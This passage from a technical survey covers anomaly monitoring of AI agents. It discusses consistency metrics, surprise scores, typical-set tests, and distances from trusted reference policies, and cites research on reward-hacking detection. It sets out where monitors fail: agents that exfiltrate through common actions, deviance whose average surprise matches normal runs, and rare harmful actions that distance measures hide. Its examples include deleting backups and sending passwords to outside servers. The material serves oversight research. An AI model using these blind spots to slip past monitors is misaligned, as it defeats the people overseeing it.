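Counting actions by type describes behavior in more detail than outcomes do but ignores order. Rabanser and colleagues measured how well repeated runs agree in both action counts and action order. For counts, they computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two runs' shares of each action type. This is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint, so it is symmetric and always finite. For order, they used the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. Subtracting each result from 1 gives a consistency score.

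Agents' runs agreed substantially more on action counts than on action order, a pattern the paper calls "what but not when". Part of this gap is built into the measures, because two runs with the same actions in a different order agree perfectly on counts, and the count score can never be lower than the order score. Still, a large gap means that normal runs contain a lot of harmless reordering, which a monitor that checks order would have to tolerate.

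*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared how consistently agents order their tool calls with how consistently they choose the arguments, a finer level of detail. Six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B) attempted each of 19 office tasks ten times, producing 1,140 traces. Most tasks were specific, such as finding Alice's email address and telling her that a meeting had moved. Four were deliberately vague, such as a request for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings. The ten tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

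*Tool-sequence similarity* (TSS) uses the same edit distance, applied to the names of the tools and averaged over all pairs of runs:

$$\text{TSS} = \underset{\text{pairs}}{\text{mean}}\left(1 - \frac{\text{EditDist}(s, s')}{\max(|s|, |s'|)}\right).$$

One run might look up a contact and send an email, while another searches the inbox first and then does the same. The edit distance between them is 1 and the longer run has three calls, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

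*Argument consistency* (AC) compares two runs step by step. It treats the arguments of a call as a set $f$ of field-value pairs, such as "recipient: Alice", and divides the number of pairs that both calls contain by the number that at least one contains:

$$\text{AC} = \underset{\text{pairs, steps}}{\text{mean}}\ \frac{|f \cap f'|}{|f \cup f'|}.$$

Two emails with the same recipient and subject but differently worded bodies share two of four distinct pairs and score 0.5.

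| | Tool-sequence similarity | Argument consistency |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Clearly specified tasks | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous tasks | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Lowest and highest model | 0.71 and 0.92 | 0.57 and 0.81 |

Final answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when the tool sequences were identical. Tool order was therefore the most stable, followed by arguments and then the text of the answers. The size of the gap between tool order and arguments is less certain, because AC compares calls by their position in the run and scores a step as zero if the tools differ. One extra call at the start of a five-call run lowers its TSS only to 0.83, but makes AC compare every later call with the wrong one, a problem Yagubyan acknowledges.

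The study also scored every trace for correctness. Combinations of model and task with a TSS of at least 0.90 were correct 90.2% of the time, against 61.2% for the rest. AC was not significantly correlated with correctness (0.12, p = 0.31), and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign. Some of this contrast comes from the scoring. A trace had to use all the necessary tools to count as correct, so leaving one out lowered both correctness and TSS, while the checks on arguments covered only a few key fields. The study also compares combinations of model and task, so it doesn't show that, among ten runs of one task, the run that differs from the others is the one that fails.

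It would be risky for an overseer to adopt the conclusion "benign", because the study is about reliability and none of its tasks tested harmful arguments. AC also could not have distinguished harmful arguments from harmless ones, since sending an email meant for Alice to a stranger lowers the score to 0.5, and so does rewording the body.

When two runs diverged, the first difference came within the first two steps in 60% of cases, and Yagubyan suggests that a monitor could compare just the first two calls with a reference run. But even the hard tasks took only three calls on average, so two steps are most of the run. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran partly newer models on questions that require searching several documents, ten times per question. Llama 3.1 70B first diverged at step 2 on about half of the questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did so on only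 4–6%. Checking only the first two calls would also miss a coding agent that contacts an outside server at step 5.

All six of Yagubyan's models date from 2024 or 2025, and agents now work on far longer tasks with tools whose results change. Stability could be better or worse there. Mehta's agents, which had only three tools, still produced between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct action sequences per ten runs, depending on the model. Mehta also found that on 5.5–10% of questions an agent followed at most two different sequences and still got the answer wrong. These cases made up 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors. A baseline built from such runs would treat the mistake as normal. (Detectors built on call sequences come up later, with monitors trained on whole trajectories.)

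### Arguments and text

Harmful tool calls often differ from harmless ones only in their arguments, so an overseer can't leave the arguments out of the baseline just because they are noisy. One solution is to replace the raw arguments with answers to a few questions about them, such as whether the agent has contacted this address before, whether the file is inside the project, and whether the request contains a stored password. The answers should vary little between normal runs, even when the wording varies a lot, and each question separates a rare, important case from the common ones. The overseer has to think of the questions in advance, but this takes less foresight than writing rules. For example, the overseer only needs to suspect that new addresses are informative, and can then learn from past runs how often the agent normally contacts one.

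Another solution is to compare arguments by meaning. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) use a model to test whether one statement implies another. Two actions are at distance 0 if each implies the other, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. The method then adds up the expected distances over the remaining steps of two runs that start from the same point, giving later steps less weight. Two searches for the same thing in different words would count as identical, which removes much of the harmless variation that AC picks up. Training agents for consistency with this measure reduced the variation in their performance between runs by up to 31% on one benchmark and 51% on another. The paper did not test whether the measure reveals deviance, and a comparison by meaning might well miss a one-letter difference between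 two addresses.

Exact comparison is useless at the finest level of detail, the text itself, so the baseline there has to be a language model that assigns probabilities to wording it has never seen.

### How well agents' decisions can be predicted

Predictions of single decisions can be fairly good when the agent has few options and the predictor has relevant examples. In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tried to predict how unfamiliar agents would bargain over money or negotiate a price. The 91 target agents, from a student competition, all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or its Lite version but had different prompts and control code, which were not given to the predictor. The predictor represented each decision as a row in a table, with columns for the state of the game, the offers so far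 and numerical summaries of the dialogue. It combined rows from the target's own earlier games with up to 3,000 rows from 13 other language models.

With no earlier games by the target agent, the best version predicted whether it would accept a bargaining offer with an AUROC of 0.67. With 16 earlier games, the AUROC was 0.83 in bargaining and 0.85 in negotiation. Predictions of the next offer's size, also made after 16 games, explained about 68% of the variation for the median agent in bargaining and 86% in negotiation. Prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same 16 games worked less well, with an AUROC of about 0.77 in bargaining and predictions of bargaining offers that were worse than always guessing the average.

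These results come from structured games where data from similar agents was available. Removing the game-state columns lowered the AUROC in negotiation from 0.83 to 0.62 for one version of the predictor. For some agents, the predicted offers were so far off that they would have dominated the averages, so the paper reports medians. An overseer who used such a predictor as a baseline would get many false alarms from those agents, even if the predictor worked well for most others.

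Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, predict decisions from something more abstract. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet. The paper assumes that a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers:

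$$\text{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\, \text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

where $a_j = 1$ is a yes to decision $j$, and $\text{logit}(z) = \ln (z/(1-z))$. They infer $z$ from some of the answers and use it to predict the others.

For highly capable models, the predictions ranked 80–95% of pairs of cases correctly. For the most capable models, they remained accurate on question forms or areas that were not used to fit the formula. An overseer could therefore learn how a strong model's decisions follow from its beliefs in one setting and notice when they stop doing so in another. Predictions for weaker models were less accurate in the original setting, and their accuracy fell much more in new ones.

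They also carried over less well between separate attempts at the same case. When Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned in writing first, about half of the variation in their probability reports for a case depended on which piece of reasoning they had written. Answers given after one piece of reasoning were generally worse at predicting answers given after another, sometimes much worse. A baseline for an agent should therefore account for what has already happened in the current run. All these tests used single decisions, and Smolin and Wilder leave other kinds of task to future work.

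A baseline that is better at predicting single decisions isn't necessarily better at predicting their outcomes. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, studied groups of language-model agents that influence each other's opinions. Knowing the opinions of an agent's neighbors improved predictions of its next opinion in all 16 settings drawn from public data, but how much it improved forecasts of the group's average opinion depended on the setting. When a model continues from its own predictions, early errors affect the later ones. These results concern groups, but the same can happen over the many steps of one agent's run. To learn which outcomes are normal, an overseer should record them directly instead of simulating them from a baseline for actions.

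### One baseline for all tasks, or one for each

Normal behavior depends on the task, so an overseer can condition the baseline on it. This replaces $q(a)$ with $q(a \mid x)$, where $x$ is the kind of task, such as fixing a bug or updating documentation. Taking $x$ from the user's request is safer than taking it from the agent's account of what it is doing.

In the earlier example, external calls made up 0.2% of steps in half of the normal tasks and 1.8% in the other half, while the deviant agent made them at 5% of steps. In runs of 320 steps, an alarm set at 15 calls for every task flags fewer than one in 1,000 normal runs, even in the busier tasks, but it catches only 64% of deviant runs. If the overseer knows which kind of task each run belongs to, the alarm can be set at five calls for the quieter tasks. In those tasks, it still flags fewer than one in 1,000 normal runs and catches practically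 every deviant one.

How much conditioning helps depends on the agent. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, analyzed 9,191 runs by six coding agents. They trained a classifier to predict success from 12 features of each run, such as its length and its share of edits. They then compared runs by how much each feature contributed to the prediction. A similarity of 1 means the contributions had the same pattern, and 0 means the patterns were unrelated.

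| Agent | Similarity across all tasks | Similarity on the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama, 405 billion parameters | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.09 | 0.32 |

By this measure, one baseline for all tasks would suit Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the Llama agents would need a separate one for each task and would still be erratic. This conclusion is tentative, because when Banerjee and Raichura compared the 12 features directly, the similarities across tasks for all six agents fell between 0.28 and 0.54, and the ordering disappeared. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also, oddly, appears less consistent within one task than across many. The same-task figure covers only 60 tasks with at least three attempts each, and these may not be typical.

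Conditioning also leaves less data for each estimate. Suppose an overseer has 1,000 past runs of five calls each by an agent with ten tools. The runs contain 4,000 pairs of consecutive calls, and 100 different pairs are possible, so each has 40 observations on average. Splitting the runs among 20 kinds of task reduces that average to two per kind of task. Many acceptable pairs will then never have occurred in a given kind of task, and the monitor will flag them when they do. Recording arguments as well would make the shortage far worse.

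Even a coarse baseline needs many runs to estimate how often an agent takes rare actions. If none of 50 past runs of a task includes an external call, the true share of runs with one could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. Mehta gives a similar bound for how often an agent returns its most common answer to a question. At the same confidence level, the observed share is within 0.78 of the true one after three runs, within 0.43 after ten and within 0.30 after 20. The three-run bound is nearly useless. Yagubyan's ten runs per task and model gave only moderately stable scores, and the paper recommends at least 30.

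An overseer can avoid choosing between one baseline and many by mixing them:

$$q(a \mid x) = \frac{n_x}{n_x + m}\, f_x(a) + \frac{m}{n_x + m}\, f(a).$$

Here $f_x(a)$ is the share of action $a$ in past runs of task $x$, $f(a)$ is its share in all past runs, $n_x$ is the number of actions recorded for task $x$, and $m$ sets how much data a task needs before its own record counts for more than the general one. If $m = 200$ and an action makes up 1% of all past actions but has never occurred in task $x$, the baseline gives it a probability of 0.5% after 200 recorded actions in that task and 0.1% after 1,800. For a kind of task with no past runs, the formula uses the general baseline. Shapira and colleagues' predictor similarly combines a target's few games with those of other agents, but it learns the weights from the data.

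## Scoring each action by how surprising it is

With a baseline in place, the monitor can score a run as it unfolds. Before each step it gives the baseline the history $H_{t-1}$ and gets back a probability for every possible next action. Once the agent has chosen $a_t$, the monitor computes

$$s_t = -\ln q(a_t \mid H_{t-1}),$$

adds the action and its result to the history, and moves on to the next step. It then combines the scores into one number for the run.

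The results of tool calls belong in the history but not in the score. If a server returns a strange error message, the step as a whole is surprising even when the agent reacts sensibly. The surprise of an observation and the action that follows it splits into two parts,

$$-\ln q(o, a \mid H) = -\ln q(o \mid H) - \ln q(a \mid H, o),$$

and only the second part is about the agent.

A baseline that ignores most of the history can miss things that are obvious in context. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, show this for tool results. They replayed 53 customer-service tasks from an online-shop benchmark, altered one tool result at a time, and used a small open language model, Qwen3-8B, to score how surprising it was. When they gave the model only the expected format of the tool's results, an error message was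 more surprising than the true result in all 53 tasks. A wrong payment identifier in an otherwise valid record was more surprising in only 18 of 37 tasks, no better than chance.

Adding the history exposed the wrong identifier in 30 of the 37 tasks, all of them among the 31 where the correct identifier had appeared earlier. A false order status remained hard to detect, and often contradicted the history only by implication. The same should hold for actions, so an email to the wrong address should score as normal under a baseline that was never given the right one.

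A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, so the monitor has to convert these into probabilities for actions. Xu and colleagues divide the probability that the model starts a tool call among the 16 tools, according to the probabilities of their names, and assign the remaining probability, that it doesn't start one, to replying to the user. They avoid scoring every token because tokens in free-form reasoning are always uncertain, while those in fixed formatting and copied arguments are almost certain.

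With unaltered results, the model was extremely confident about the next action. The median entropy was about 0.005 nats, out of a possible 2.83. At that entropy, any action other than the model's top prediction has a surprise of at least 7 nats. This confidence doesn't show that the model would predict a different agent correctly. If it were wrong but equally confident, a monitor that used it as a baseline would flag many sensible actions.

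### Sum, mean or maximum

In the earlier example of the coding agent with four kinds of action, suppose the baseline instead uses the true frequencies. A read then has a surprise of 0.92 nats, a search 1.05, a write 1.43 and an external call 4.61. The average is 1.12 nats per step, with a standard deviation of 0.40.

Adding up surprise works well when deviance is spread over many steps. But a normal run of 200 steps totals about 225 nats, far more than a short run with several bad steps, so the overseer should compare sums only between runs of similar length. Taking the mean removes this effect of length but doesn't make a single bad step easier to see.

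Suppose the agent once deletes a backup, an action the baseline assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000. The deletion has a surprise of 9.2 nats, 8.1 more than the average step.

| Steps in the run | Extra surprise from the deletion | Standard deviation of the sum in normal runs | Normal runs with an equally rare action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.1 | 4.0 | 1% |
| 400 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 4% |
| 1,600 | 8.1 | 16.1 | 15% |

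In a run of 100 steps, the deletion raises the sum by two standard deviations, which an overseer might notice. In a run of 1,600 steps, it raises the sum by only half a standard deviation, so ordinary variation hides the increase. Taking the mean gives the same ratios, because it divides both the increase and the standard deviation by the number of steps.

The maximum is 9.2 nats however long the run is, so extra steps don't dilute the deletion. But a longer normal run has more chances to include an equally rare action, as the last column shows. The table understates this problem because it assumes only one such action exists. When a baseline describes arguments, many harmless commands may each have a probability of 1 in 10,000. If together they make up 1% of normal steps, 63% of normal 100-step runs will contain at least one of them and score as high as the run with the deletion.

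The score for an action that has never occurred before also depends on the minimum probability the overseer chose for such actions. A minimum of 1 in 10,000 gives a score of 9.2 nats, and 1 in a million gives 13.8. The highest score in a run may therefore depend more on this setting than on the agent's behavior.

An overseer who expects both kinds of deviance can use the mean and the maximum together, each with its own threshold. False alarms from both count toward the same limit, so each threshold has to be a little stricter than it would be alone. Averaging over about the last ten steps is a compromise between the two that suits short bursts of bad behavior.

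### Allowing for the number of good options

Plain surprise penalizes an agent for having choices. Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, a study of how an observer can predict people walking through mazes, point out that if two routes are equally good, even a well-informed baseline gives each a probability of at most 0.5. A person who moves perfectly through an open area therefore keeps collecting surprise. Their alternative score compares the action with the most likely one:

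$$\text{gap}(a) = \ln\bigl(1 + q_{\max} - q(a)\bigr).$$

It is zero for every action that ties for first place. Another correction subtracts the baseline's entropy at that step, which is the surprise the baseline itself expects:

$$\text{excess}(a) = -\ln q(a) - H(q).$$

If the baseline is right, this score averages zero in normal runs, whatever their length. Here are the three scores in nats for three invented steps:

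| Step | Probability of the action | Surprise | Gap | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads one of ten equally likely files | 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Skips a test it runs 90% of the time | 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 0.59 | 2.0 |
| Deletes a folder, when the baseline expected a read (50%), a search (30%) or a write (20%) | 1 in a million | 13.8 | 0.41 | 12.8 |

Plain surprise doesn't distinguish the choice of file from the skipped test. The other two scores do, but the gap gives the deletion a lower score than the skipped test. The gap can never exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69, so it hardly separates unlikely actions from nearly impossible ones. The logarithm of the ratio, $\ln(q_{\max}/q(a))$, avoids this problem and is still zero for actions tied as most likely. It is 0 for the choice of file, 2.2 for the skipped test and 13.1 for the deletion.

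The excess score works only if the baseline spreads its probability across the agent's good options when there are several. An overconfident baseline puts nearly all its probability on one option, which leaves almost no entropy to subtract.

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 definitions from brain research. Some of them always rank single events in the same order. For example, $1 - q(a)$ rises whenever $-\ln q(a)$ does, so a monitor can use either to rank single actions. The choice matters when the monitor adds up scores over several steps. Under $1 - q(a)$, a skipped test scores 0.9 and the deletion 1.0, so two skipped tests outweigh a deletion.

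Other definitions measure something else entirely. *Bayesian surprise* is the amount by which an event changes the observer's beliefs. If $\pi$ is the belief about how often the agent does something, and $\pi'$ is the belief after seeing the latest action, it is

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi').$$

Suppose two baselines both put external calls at 10%. One rests on the equivalent of ten observed actions and the other on 1,000. The next external call has a surprise of 2.3 nats under both, but its Bayesian surprise is 0.53 under the first baseline and 0.0045 under the second, which has little left to learn. (These figures use a beta distribution for the belief, a standard choice for an unknown rate.)

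A *confidence-corrected* definition compares the old belief with the belief of someone who has seen only the latest action, so that a violated expectation counts for more if the observer was sure of it. This reverses the order, giving 3.4 nats for the first baseline and 4.9 for the second.

Bayesian surprise would make a poor alarm, because a rare action with a well-known frequency scores close to zero, however harmful it is. It could still help an overseer choose which past runs to check by hand, since it is high where the baseline was built from too little data.

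### When deviance is less surprising than normal behavior

An agent can also misbehave by doing something common too often. Suppose the coding agent stops working on its task and reads every private file it can open. Every step is a read with a surprise of 0.92 nats, while steps in normal runs average 1.12. A monitor that flags high surprise will rate this run as less suspicious than nearly all normal runs.

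The baseline correctly assigns reading the highest probability at each step, so 100 reads in a row is the single most likely run of 100 steps. But that run's probability is only about $10^{-40}$. Normal runs nearly always contain a mixture of actions because there are far more mixed runs, even though each is less likely than this one.

Researchers found this problem in image models. An old proposal for detecting unfamiliar inputs was to train a model on normal data and reject any input to which it assigns a low probability. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this with the photographs and house numbers mentioned earlier. For a model trained on the photographs, new photographs had an average surprise of 3.46 bits per pixel value, while house numbers had only 2.39. An image has 3,072 values, so a house number was on average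 about 3,300 bits less surprising than the kind of picture the model was trained on.

The same thing happened with two other types of model and several other pairs of datasets. It also persisted throughout training, so stopping early wouldn't have helped. But when the datasets were swapped, so that the model was trained on house numbers, the photographs did score as more surprising.

A year later, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed flagging data that is either too surprising or not surprising enough. Applied to a run of $n$ steps, their test raises an alarm if

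$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t - H(q)\right| > \varepsilon.$$

The runs that pass make up the baseline's *typical set*. The agent that only reads fails after 100 steps because its average surprise is five standard deviations below normal.

Nalisnick and colleagues got much better results when they replaced the model's theoretical entropy $H(q)$ with the average surprise of its training data. The poor baseline from the earlier four-action example shows why this can help. Its entropy is 1.31 nats, but normal runs average 1.215 under it and deviant runs average 1.259. A test centered on 1.31 would flag normal runs before deviant ones because the normal average is farther from 1.31.

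They set $\varepsilon$ by drawing many random batches from held-out data and measuring how far the batch averages deviated. For agents, the overseer should again draw whole runs.

The test caught several of the cases that the simple rule had missed, but for the same pair of datasets it could succeed with one type of model and fail with another. Explanations of the simple rule's failures have also changed. The 2018 paper attributed them to the variance of the data and the shape of the model's density, and the 2019 paper to typical sets. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem later proposed the entropy explanation described above. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026, so an overseer has no settled remedy.

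Flagging low surprise as well as high surprise makes the test less likely to catch deviance that raises surprise. If an overseer allows 1% false alarms and divides them equally between the two sides, the upper threshold moves from 2.33 to 2.58 standard deviations above the average. A kind of deviance that raises the average by three standard deviations then sets off an alarm in 66% of runs, down from 75%. Allowing 0.9% on the high side and 0.1% on the low side avoids most of this loss. Detection is then 74%, and the test still catches the agent that only reads.

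Acceptable but monotonous runs are harder to deal with. If a user asks for a summary of every file in a folder, a well-behaved agent will also do nothing but read, and the test will flag it. A separate baseline for each kind of task would help if the overseer has seen enough similar tasks.

The test can also miss a deviant agent whose average surprise matches a normal agent's. An agent that reads in 94.4% of steps and makes external calls in the other 5.6% has an average surprise of 1.12 nats, the same as a normal agent. It makes external calls at more than five times the normal rate, but its many unsurprising reads bring the average back down. In long runs, a two-sided test that flags 1% of normal runs flags only about 22% of this agent's runs, and making the runs even longer doesn't raise that figure. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that the test can fail if the deviant behavior's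 typical set lies inside the baseline's, which is more likely when the baseline has high entropy and therefore a larger typical set.

Counting actions would expose this agent at once. In 100 steps it makes about 94 reads, while a normal agent averages 40, with a standard deviation of about 5. Average surprise discards the counts by reducing the whole run to one number.

### A model's surprise at its own output

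In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested how much surprise reveals about mistakes, using written mathematics rather than tool use. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model, worked through problems step by step and got 26% of them right, while a monitor tried to flag wrong solutions as they were being written.

In one version, the monitor used a process reward model, a second language model trained to judge the steps of mathematical solutions. In another, it used the probabilities that Mistral had given to the tokens it wrote, which took almost no extra computation to obtain. This version scored each step by the probability of its least likely token, the most informative of the summaries the researchers tried. It raised an alarm at the first step whose score crossed a threshold set from labeled examples (a later section covers the method). In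 effect, this monitor takes the maximum surprise within each step and then across steps.

With a target false-alarm rate near 0.3, the process reward model caught more than 90% of wrong solutions, while Mistral's own probabilities caught about 50%. Random alarms would have caught 30%, so the probabilities carried some information. Scores that used the full distribution over possible tokens did no better than the simple version.

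This experiment used Mistral's own probabilities instead of an outside baseline, so it doesn't show that baselines make weak monitors. Those probabilities describe Mistral's own policy and predict its behavior about as well as anything could, so bad prediction can't explain the misses. The misses probably occur because Mistral gets three-quarters of these problems wrong, which makes wrong steps normal behavior for it and many of its errors, in the terms used earlier, objectionable but usual.

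An outside baseline could do better or worse. One built from correct solutions might make wrong steps stand out, along with every harmless quirk of Mistral's style. Schirmer and colleagues did not test this. The process reward model was also trained for exactly this kind of judgment, and overseers of agents will often lack such a model. When they do have one, the result is a good reason to prefer it to surprise scores.

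### Using surprise to decide when to look closer

An action may be surprising only because of a wrong assumption in the baseline, so the monitor can try a better model instead of raising an alarm. Pöppel and Kopp built an observer that works this way, using 687 maze runs from an online study. In some runs the participant could see the whole maze and the exit, in others they didn't know which of four exits was the right one, and in the rest they saw only the area around them.

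The observer starts with its simplest model, which assumes that the person knows the maze and where the exit is. It adds up the surprise of each move, and when the total passes 20 nats, it checks which of three simple models best explains the moves so far and continues with that one, which may be the one it was already using. Somebody who wanders from exit to exit looks erratic under the first model but sensible under a model in which the person doesn't know which exit is right.

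| Observer | Average surprise per run | Time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Switches between simple models | 34.2 | 2.6 ms |
| One full model of everything the person might know | 43.7 | 33.2 ms |
| Simplest model only | 47.8 | 1.2 ms |

Switching predicted better than the full model with less than a tenth of the computation. The comparison somewhat favors switching, because after a switch, the total surprise for the run is that of the new model, which was chosen for fitting moves already seen. The full model did badly partly because it included too many possibilities. In runs where the participant could see everything, average surprise was 29.1 for the full model and 13.8 for the simplest model.

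Pöppel and Kopp tested prediction and computing time, but not the detection of deviance. A run that none of the acceptable models explains would be the case relevant to monitoring, and they leave recognizing such runs to future work.

Two details of the design would also need changing. Plain surprise only accumulates, so the normal coding agent would pass 20 nats after about 18 steps without doing anything odd. Subtracting the entropy at each step would prevent this. The observer raises its threshold by 50% after every check, which saves time, but in a monitor it would mean that the more erratically an agent behaved, the more surprise it could accumulate before the next check.

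A monitor that investigates only after a surprise will miss deviance that isn't surprising. If surprise triggers an investigation in 60% of deviant runs, the monitor can detect at most 60% of them, however good the investigation is. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a proposal for monitoring and regulating deployed AI systems, avoids this limit. After every interaction, it infers hidden levels of risk from the AI system's data, hardware and model, and this step "is not gated by a Surprise threshold". It uses surprise only to direct extra investigation. Its surprise score covers the AI system's inputs as well as its actions, so a strange request from a user would also attract attention.

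Banerjee and Raju also bound how often surprise can exceed a threshold $\tau$. If surprise can't be negative, the share of interactions above the threshold is at most the average surprise divided by $\tau$. This bound is loose. For the coding agent with an accurate baseline and a threshold of 4.6 nats, it allows up to 24% of steps to be flagged, while the true figure is 1%. The case for CENTRY as a whole rests on theorems like this, many of which need strong assumptions, and on an illustrative example. An overseer who wanted to use surprise to trigger extra checking would still have to measure, on the agent's own runs, how much checking it triggers and how much deviance that checking finds.

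## Measuring distance from a trusted reference policy

Surprise depends on the one action the agent took. If an overseer can also see the probabilities of the actions the agent didn't take, they can compare its whole distribution with a reference policy's in the same situation. Suppose a coding agent runs out of disk space and has a 20% chance of deleting the backups, while the reference policy has a one-in-a-million chance. If the agent happens to choose something else, its action may look ordinary, but the two distributions still differ.

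The comparison also removes the agent's randomness from the score. When an agent picks one of ten equally good files at random, each pick has a surprise of 2.3 nats, but the distance is zero if the reference policy picks in the same way. An overseer who knows the agent's probabilities can calculate the divergence by subtracting their entropy from the average surprise.

To measure this distance, the overseer has to either read both policies' action probabilities, which aren't available for many commercial language models, or put each policy in the same situation many times and count its actions. Counting is slow for rare actions, since it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1% action even once. Counting can also make identical policies look different. If both choose evenly among ten actions, 100 samples from each will on average make them look about 0.02 nats apart on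 the Jensen-Shannon measure defined next.

### Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger distance

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, mentioned earlier for comparing action counts, measures how far each distribution is from their midpoint, $m = \frac{1}{2}(p + p_{\text{ref}})$:

$$\text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2} D(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, m).$$

Here $p$ is the agent's distribution over its next action and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy's. The result lies between 0 and $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, even where KL divergence is infinite. (Some papers take the square root and call it the Jensen-Shannon distance.) The Hellinger distance, which lies between 0 and 1, compares the square roots of the probabilities:

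$$\text{Hellinger} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a \left(\sqrt{p(a)} - \sqrt{p_{\text{ref}}(a)}\right)^2}.$$

None of these measures depends on how harmful an action is, as two invented cases show. In the first, the reference policy searches for a function 90% of the time and reads through the files 10% of the time, while the agent does the reverse. In the second, the agent behaves like the reference policy except that it has a 1% chance of deleting the backups, while the reference policy has a one in a million chance.

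| | KL from reference | Jensen-Shannon | Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless difference in habits | 1.76 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 1% chance of deleting the backups | 0.082 | 0.0035 | 0.070 |

The harmless habit is farther from the reference policy on every measure, by a factor of 21 for KL, about 100 for Jensen-Shannon and 9 for Hellinger. The Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed 0.69 times the total variation distance, so a 1% difference in behavior can't produce more than 0.007 nats, however unlikely the action is under the reference policy. KL has no such limit, so it is better at exposing rare actions but also rises sharply for harmless new ones.

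Skill, like habit, can increase an agent's distance from the reference policy. If the reference policy is an older, weaker agent, a better agent will often choose differently because it has found a better way to do the task.

### From single steps to whole runs

Distances at single steps add up to a distance between whole runs. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, a method for comparing agents on recorded runs, write the probability of a trajectory as the product of the agent's action probabilities and the environment's response probabilities. If two agents work in the same environment, its responses cancel when one probability is divided by the other. This leaves the chain rule:

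$$D(P \,\|\, P_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\bigl(p(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}) \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid H_{t-1})\bigr)\right],$$

where $P$ and $P_{\text{ref}}$ are the two distributions over trajectories and $T$ is the number of steps. The left side is the *trajectory KL*. The right side adds up the KL divergence at each step and averages the total over the histories that the watched agent produces when it runs.

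The measured distance depends on whether the overseer averages over the agent's histories or the reference policy's. Suppose the agent opens a folder of stored passwords in half of its runs and the reference policy does so in 1%. Once inside, the agent sends the passwords to an outside server 90% of the time and the reference policy 0.1% of the time. The KL divergence at that step is 5.9 nats. It contributes 2.9 nats to an average over the agent's histories but only 0.06 to an average over the reference policy's, because the reference policy rarely opens the folder.

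Using the agent's histories has a drawback too, because the reference policy must then assign probabilities in situations it would rarely reach. *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) points out that the reference policy's behavior in those situations may be poor or arbitrary. Distance from it then means little. This is a particular concern when the reference is a learned imitation, which a later section covers.

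### Polynomaly, an early test

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) introduced a benchmark called Polynomaly to test whether distance from a trusted policy can reveal reward hacking. An AI system is reward hacking when it scores well on the measure it was trained on while doing worse at what its designers wanted. The policies were neural networks that controlled cars in a traffic simulation or set social-distancing rules in a simulated COVID epidemic.

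In one task, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge onto the highway, slowing the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their car on the ramp so that highway traffic never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the car's passengers stuck.

Pan and colleagues trained networks of many sizes for each of five tasks. One of them labeled each network acceptable or problematic by how well it did on the true goal, and they left out ambiguous cases. The trusted policy was a small or medium-sized network with acceptable results. They ran each unknown policy 5 times in traffic and 32 times in the epidemic, and compared its action probabilities with the trusted policy's in the situations the unknown policy reached. They then took either the mean of these distances or their range, the largest minus the smallest. (Their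 version of the Hellinger distance leaves out the square root.)

| Task | Policies (problematic) | AUROC, mean Jensen-Shannon | AUROC, mean Hellinger | AUROC, range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, goals wrongly weighted | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
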